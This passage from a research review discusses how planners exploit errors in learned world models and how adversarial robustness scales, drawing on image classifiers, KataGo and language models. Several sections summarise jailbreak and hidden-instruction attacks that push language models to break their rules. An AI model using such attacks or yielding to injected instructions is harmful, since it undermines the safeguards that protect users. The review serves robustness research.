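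A second measurement shows the same pattern. Zhang and Li calculated how much worse the top-scored plan was than the best available one, on a scale where 0 means always picking the best plan and 1 means picking at random. On PointMaze and Push-T, this gap was 0.3 to 0.4 among the first round's candidates and about 0.6 among the last round's. By the last round, the planner has already used the same score to select the candidates several times, so the remaining differences between them are the ones the score measures least accurately. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the planner's own selection leaves the score less useful for choosing among the remaining plans.

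They also tested whether better dynamics would help by scoring each plan on the image it really led to, which removed all prediction error. On PointMaze, the measure fell from 0.61 to 0.06, so a better predictor would make the choice nearly perfect. On Push-T it fell only from 0.58 to 0.53. The fault there lies in the distance between encodings, which a better dynamics model alone would not fix. Zhang and Li trained a new score for each of these two tasks. Both new scores ranked a fixed set of plans more accurately, but neither raised the success rate.

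Replanning hides much of this weakness. When the agent executed only the first part of each plan and then replanned from a new image, the small search succeeded on 89.6% of PointMaze episodes, compared with 61.8% for a single plan. A system that replans often can succeed even if its model regularly leads it to choose the wrong plan. Its success rate, the measure most scaling studies report, is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable the model is.

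### Planning with the true dynamics

Replacing a dynamics model with the real simulator is the most direct way to find out how much the model's errors matter. Hamrick and colleagues did this with MuZero. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *IMWM*, did the same with LeWorldModel, keeping the encoder, the distance score and the search budget of 9,000 sequences unchanged. With exact dynamics, success fell from 87.7% to 85.5% on a two-room navigation task and rose from 66.2% to 76.8% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube.

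Gao, Han and colleagues found that in 86 of 87 failed episodes on the navigation task, and 127 of 139 on the cube task, none of the planner's candidates reached the goal. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have left many of the failures in place. They conclude that the search was the bottleneck. When they added a second model that had learned from demonstrations which actions look promising, and started each search from a similar demonstration, success rose to 99.2% on the navigation task and 94.7% on the cube task with the same budget.

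Their explanation may be incomplete, because the score guides the search. If the distance between encodings leads the planner towards a wall and away from the door, the candidates will contain no successful plan, however large the budget is. Sommer and Schilling (2026), in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*, compared two scores on the same kind of two-room task, also with LeWorldModel. For goals 25 steps away, the cross-entropy method succeeded 84.0% of the time with the usual distance and 100% with a learned estimate of how many steps remained. For goals 100 steps away, the figures were 13.3% and 73.0%. Every case used 9,000 rollouts, so the score explains much of the difference. With a different world model, the learned estimate did not improve success at 100 steps, so this remedy isn't reliable either.

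Sommer and Schilling's main contribution is a planner made by freezing the world model and training a network to revise a plan repeatedly so that the model predicts a better outcome. The planner needs only 9 rollouts per decision and succeeded in 94% to 100% of two-room episodes, including those with distant goals.

This planner looks weak by rollout count, but its training put a lot of optimisation pressure on one frozen model, as training a policy inside a model does. This gave it ample opportunity to learn the model's errors. Sommer and Schilling limit this by clipping every planned action to within a fixed number of standard deviations of the recorded ones, to keep imagined plans where the model has data. But the clipping restricts each action separately, so a sequence of ordinary actions can still lead to an unfamiliar state.

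### How much search is enough

In *How Much Planning Is Enough?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest search budget that does about as well as the full one, which was 9,000 sequences in most cases. They tested five world-model planners on up to four tasks, running reduced budgets on the same episodes as the full budget. For each planner and task, they accepted the first reduced budget whose performance was very probably within a set tolerance of the full budget's.

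The accepted search budgets ranged from 3.3% to 80% of the full budget, depending on both the model and the task. LeWorldModel needed 80% to reach a target with a two-link arm but only 13.3% to move a cube. A developer therefore can't work out one safe search budget and apply it to every model and task.

The reduced search had a higher success rate than the full one in 8 of the 16 pairs, and the rates were equal in 4. Most of the differences were a few points, which could easily be chance. The exception was a planner called INTACT, which succeeded on the reaching task 100% of the time with 3.3% of the budget and 85% with all of it.

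INTACT has a network that proposes actions directly, and the search then refines the proposal. One round was evidently enough, and the other 29 made the plans worse. That looks like overoptimization against a fixed model, with the search moving from a good starting point to plans that scored well but performed worse. But Li and colleagues did not run the search with true dynamics, so the cause could be the score, as on Push-T, rather than the predictor. The result also comes from one planner on one task, and the same planner lost only 2 points with the full search on the cube task.

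The case may also show that a policy prior gives only limited protection, since thirty rounds of the cross-entropy method can end far from the network's first proposal.

### Video models that show success too often

Large video generators are the biggest models now proposed for planning, and there is early evidence that they can wrongly predict success. WorldOracle, a benchmark from October 2026, includes cases where a video model showed a robot grasping an object successfully but the real grasp failed.

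A planner that generated videos of a thousand possible grasps and kept the most successful-looking ones would favour grasps that the model wrongly shows succeeding. Scaling the model may not correct this bias if the training videos contain few failed grasps, since people rarely publish footage of them. More recordings of failures, including those the planner causes, seem more likely to help than a larger network trained on the same videos.

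## Do weak points survive when models are scaled up?

Success rates on ordinary tasks are a poor measure of a model's rarest errors, so people who want to know whether scale removes those errors usually search for them. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or altered to make a model fail. The best-known ones are photographs with barely noticeable changes that make an image classifier name the wrong object.

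A planner searches for actions that the model predicts will turn out well, much as an attacker searches for inputs that the model gets wrong. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (2019) describes planning as "effectively an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In its example, a planner controlling a simulated chemical reactor switched the valves abruptly, and the model's predictions strayed far from the reactor's actual behavior. Gleave and FAR.AI make a similar comparison for systems trained against a reward model. If the comparison holds, experiments that attack larger and larger models may show what weak points stronger planners will find in them.

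### Image classifiers

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Classifiers were already close to 100% accurate on the unaltered photographs, but when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 3% of its range, the best classifier was right about 71% of the time.

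The usual defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of 6 million to 316 million parameters this way, on 5 million to 100 million images, and fitted their loss with

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of images and the other letters are constants. Scaling shrinks the first two terms but leaves E unchanged. By choosing N and D with this law, they raised accuracy under attack to 73.71%. The law also predicts that accuracy will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their largest training runs.

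People don't do much better than 90% either. Three members of the team and GPT-4 looked at the 2,629 attacked images that fooled the best network, and the team concluded that 727 no longer clearly showed the original object. Some of what looked like a permanent weakness was therefore a fault in the test. The slow progress below 90% is still discouraging, because the training targeted exactly the errors that the test measured.

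*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, 2025) compared 36 existing vision models. On average, the attack success rate fell by 3.2% with ten times as much training data and by 13.4% with a model ten times larger. Most of the attacks were fixed changes such as random noise, masks or a different artistic style, so the study measures how well models handle unfamiliar images more than how well they withstand a search for their worst errors.

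### Language models of very different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) attacked two families of language models, Pythia (7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 billion to 14 billion). They trained the models on six classification tasks, such as recognising spam, and tested whether Qwen2.5 models would refuse harmful requests. Two of the classification tasks used human preference comparisons, the kind of data used to train reward models. An attack on a classifier succeeded if the model classified an example correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it.

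Without any defensive training, larger models resisted attack better on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it fooled a model with 6.7 billion parameters more often than one with 124 million, and on a task that compared word lengths, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models refused harmful requests more reliably, but Howe and colleagues attribute this to the safety training those models had already received. At every size, attackers who used more computing power succeeded more often.

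Two studies disagree in a similar way. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) flipped the labels on some examples in a prompt and found that, among 21 language models, those with more capacity tolerated more wrong labels, provided they could do the task in the first place. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found no such pattern in reward models. A model with 3 billion parameters generally withstood attacks better than the 1-billion and 8-billion models from the same family.

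Adversarial training improved robustness much more reliably than increasing model size did. On several of Howe and colleagues' tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% after five rounds of training, and further rounds brought models of every size below 5%. Larger models needed fewer attacked examples to reach a given level of robustness, but more computation overall because each example took more. They also resisted a slightly altered attack that they had not trained on better than smaller models did, but no model reliably resisted a more heavily altered one.

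This partly supports the optimists' claim that a larger model learns more from each mistake, but what it learns applies only to errors similar to those it has seen.

### Why defence might win eventually

Howe and colleagues then asked what happens if both sides use more compute. For each size of Pythia model, they plotted the compute an attacker needed for a 2% success rate against the compute the defender had used for adversarial training, with both on logarithmic scales. A slope of 1 would mean that the success rate stays the same when both sides double their compute. Every slope was below 1, so attackers gained. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who had also doubled theirs would have more than enough.

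Their suggestion that defence may win in the end comes from comparing models of different sizes. The lines for larger models lie further up and to the left, so the same spending on defence forces the attacker to spend more. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that an attack costs k·√D, where D is the spending on defence, and that k is five times higher for a model ten times larger. A defender who keeps the same model has to spend 100 times as much to make attacks ten times as expensive. A defender who spends ten times as much and also switches to the larger model makes attacks 5 × √10, or about 16, times as expensive. The attacker's costs then grow faster than the defender's, even though they grow more slowly when model size is fixed.

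Howe and colleagues say only that this could happen if the trend continues. The plot covers one task and models of up to about 12 billion parameters, and the slopes were worse for the defender when the attack was new. Still, the third view depends on the same kind of ratio, with a planner in place of the attacker.

Part of a larger model's advantage against attackers is that each attempt takes more computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured attackers' success per unit of computation as Qwen2.5 models grew from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters. It fell by a factor of 19.7 for one attack and only 2.6 for another. The largest model has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so much of the first figure may reflect the extra computation per attempt. Similarly, a planner with a fixed computing budget would examine fewer candidates with a larger world model.

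### The attacks on KataGo

KataGo, a free Go program far stronger than any human player, resembles a planner more than a classifier does because it searches before every move. Like AlphaZero, it is given the rules, so only its learned judgements can be wrong. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reported that an attacking program, first described in 2022, won over 97% of its games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

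The attacker plays Go poorly and loses to amateurs, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of certain ring-shaped groups of stones. During most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, which is close to the largest possible error. It often detected the danger only one move before it lost the group.

KataGo's win rate against the attacker rose slowly with more search. KataGo won 18% of 50 games when it ran a million simulations per move, and 28% of 50 when it ran ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Going from 3% to 28% took about 2,400 times as much search.

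KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions of this kind. The original attacker then almost never won, but after further training it won 47% of games against the improved program at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The table gives results for several of those attackers.

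| Defence | Simulations per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions taken from known attacks | 512 | 91% |
| The same, with a later version of KataGo | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 512 | 81% |
| The same | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when the defender ran 4,096 simulations. But that attacker had used less than 5% as much compute as the defender's training, while the one in the fourth row had used 26%. Most of the reliable attacks exploited variants of the original weakness. The differences between these variants are trivial to a human player, but the programs did not apply what they had learned about one variant to the others.

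These experiments varied the defender's search and training but did not systematically vary the size of its network. They show that a system can be far better than people on average and still have a serious weak point that is hard to find by accident. KataGo appeared in 2019, and many players use it as a partner and for analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness before them. KataGo's millions of practice games against itself had not corrected it either.

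### More thinking time

Language models that reason before they answer can spend extra computing on each question, much as KataGo can on each move. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether this makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack, without training them against the attacks. On tasks with an unambiguous right answer, the success rate of most attacks fell towards zero as the models thought for longer. When 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its rules, they needed 11 attempts on average at the lowest level of thinking and 22.6 at the highest. But on requests where human judges disagreed about what the rules allowed, attackers kept finding loopholes however long the model thought.

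Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found similar gains in 12 open models. One model's resistance to instructions hidden in a document rose from about 35% to 75% when its reasoning budget grew from 100 tokens to 16,000. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, and that model size doesn't explain why some models benefit more than others.

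The benefit disappeared when Wu and colleagues counted failures anywhere in the reasoning, not just in the final answer. By that measure, another model's resistance to hidden instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as its reasoning got longer. Each extra step adds a chance of failure, just as each extra candidate makes a planner more likely to come across an overrated plan.

The model under attack does the thinking, so the closest equivalent in planning is a reward model that reasons before it scores a plan. The evidence on such reward models is less encouraging. Raychev and colleagues' thinking judges were more accurate than their non-thinking ones but usually produced worse policies.

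### Does a planner behave like an attacker?

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested the comparison directly on DINO-WM, JEPA-WM and LeWorldModel, the image-based world models discussed earlier. They kept each model fixed, ran the planner once without replanning, and executed the plan it had after each round of search. In seven of thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that a plan from an earlier round had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%.

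With DINO-WM on the Wall task, the cross-entropy method succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the outcomes the model predicted kept improving. Zhang and Li had found that a larger search helped, but they compared only two search budgets, so they could have missed a peak between them. Tian and colleagues also measured how much of the predicted difference between two candidate plans was real. This share fell from 85% at round 10 to 44% at round 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors.

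They traced the failures on Wall to the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored position labels. The model learned both scales, and its ordinary test error looked normal. The planner exploited the contradiction by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining on corrected labels raised success from 39% to 82%. A larger network trained on the original labels would presumably have learned the same mistake.

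Limiting each action to the range in the training data reduced the failures on Wall but not on a cube-moving task, where the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences that the model mispredicted. Tian and colleagues had more success with a small second network that uses the predicted states to estimate what the actions between them added up to. When the planner penalised plans whose actions didn't match this estimate, success on Wall rose to 76%, compared with 61% for an ensemble penalty of the kind described earlier. The check did not help planners that were already reliable, and it lowered one planner's success from 67% to 52%.

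A planner can therefore find adversarial examples without an opponent and without seeking errors. How it searches also matters. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025), the synthetic-data work mentioned earlier, compared two planners on a maze task with the same model. The gradient planner's prediction gap grew as the planner improved its plan, while the cross-entropy method had almost no gap. Many attackers also use gradients, because a gradient shows directly which small change will move the model's output most.

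Still, a planner that picks the highest-scoring plan exploits errors less than an attacker who can see them and picks the plan with the largest one. In the worked example from the first section, the attacker's plan has an error of m·σ on average, and its real value is no better than average. The planner's gap is m·σ²/√(1+σ²), which is a fraction σ/√(1+σ²) of the attacker's. That fraction is 0.71 when σ is 1, 0.45 when σ is 0.5 and 0.10 when σ is 0.1. So when errors follow a bell curve, a planner behaves less like an attacker as its model becomes more accurate.

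This does not hold for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier power-law example, a planner choosing among a million candidate plans usually picks the one with the largest error, as an attacker would.

Planners with a good policy prior also differ from attackers because they mostly examine familiar plans, while attackers can try inputs that nobody would normally produce. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (2022) takes this furthest, replacing the separate planner with a model that generates whole trajectories like the recorded ones, so that planning becomes almost the same as sampling. KataGo's weakness stayed hidden until an opponent steered games into the positions that reveal it, partly because KataGo's own play rarely led there.

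For these reasons, the success rates don't carry over. A dedicated opponent achieved a 97% win rate after long training against one frozen program, and a planner making a single decision searches far less than that. A developer also can't use the slopes Howe and colleagues measured to predict how fast a planner will outpace its world model. The attack results are more relevant to a policy trained inside a frozen model, since that training can run for millions of steps against the same errors.

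Fixing known errors doesn't guarantee that a model will withstand a new search, and this lesson does carry over to planners. Tseng and colleagues' defended programs beat the attackers they had trained against but lost to new ones. A planner also searches anew when it runs on a corrected model, so rerunning old failures is a weak test of the correction. Agrawal and colleagues found something similar when they retrained a world model on the real outcomes of the gradient planner's plans. Success on the maze rose from 68% to 88%, but on two other tasks it stayed at 76% and 80%. Adversarial training, which looks for errors near the recorded data, raised those two to 92% and 96%. Bakshi and Bose's reward model improved a great deal when it learned from the planner's own trajectories, so the planner's data can help, but it may not be enough.

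The finding that size alone is an unreliable defence probably also applies to world models, at least for errors that come from the data. The more hopeful finding that larger models learn more from each corrected error probably applies too, though none of these studies tested it on a world model.

The Go results apply almost directly to planners that do face opponents, such as trading or negotiating agents.
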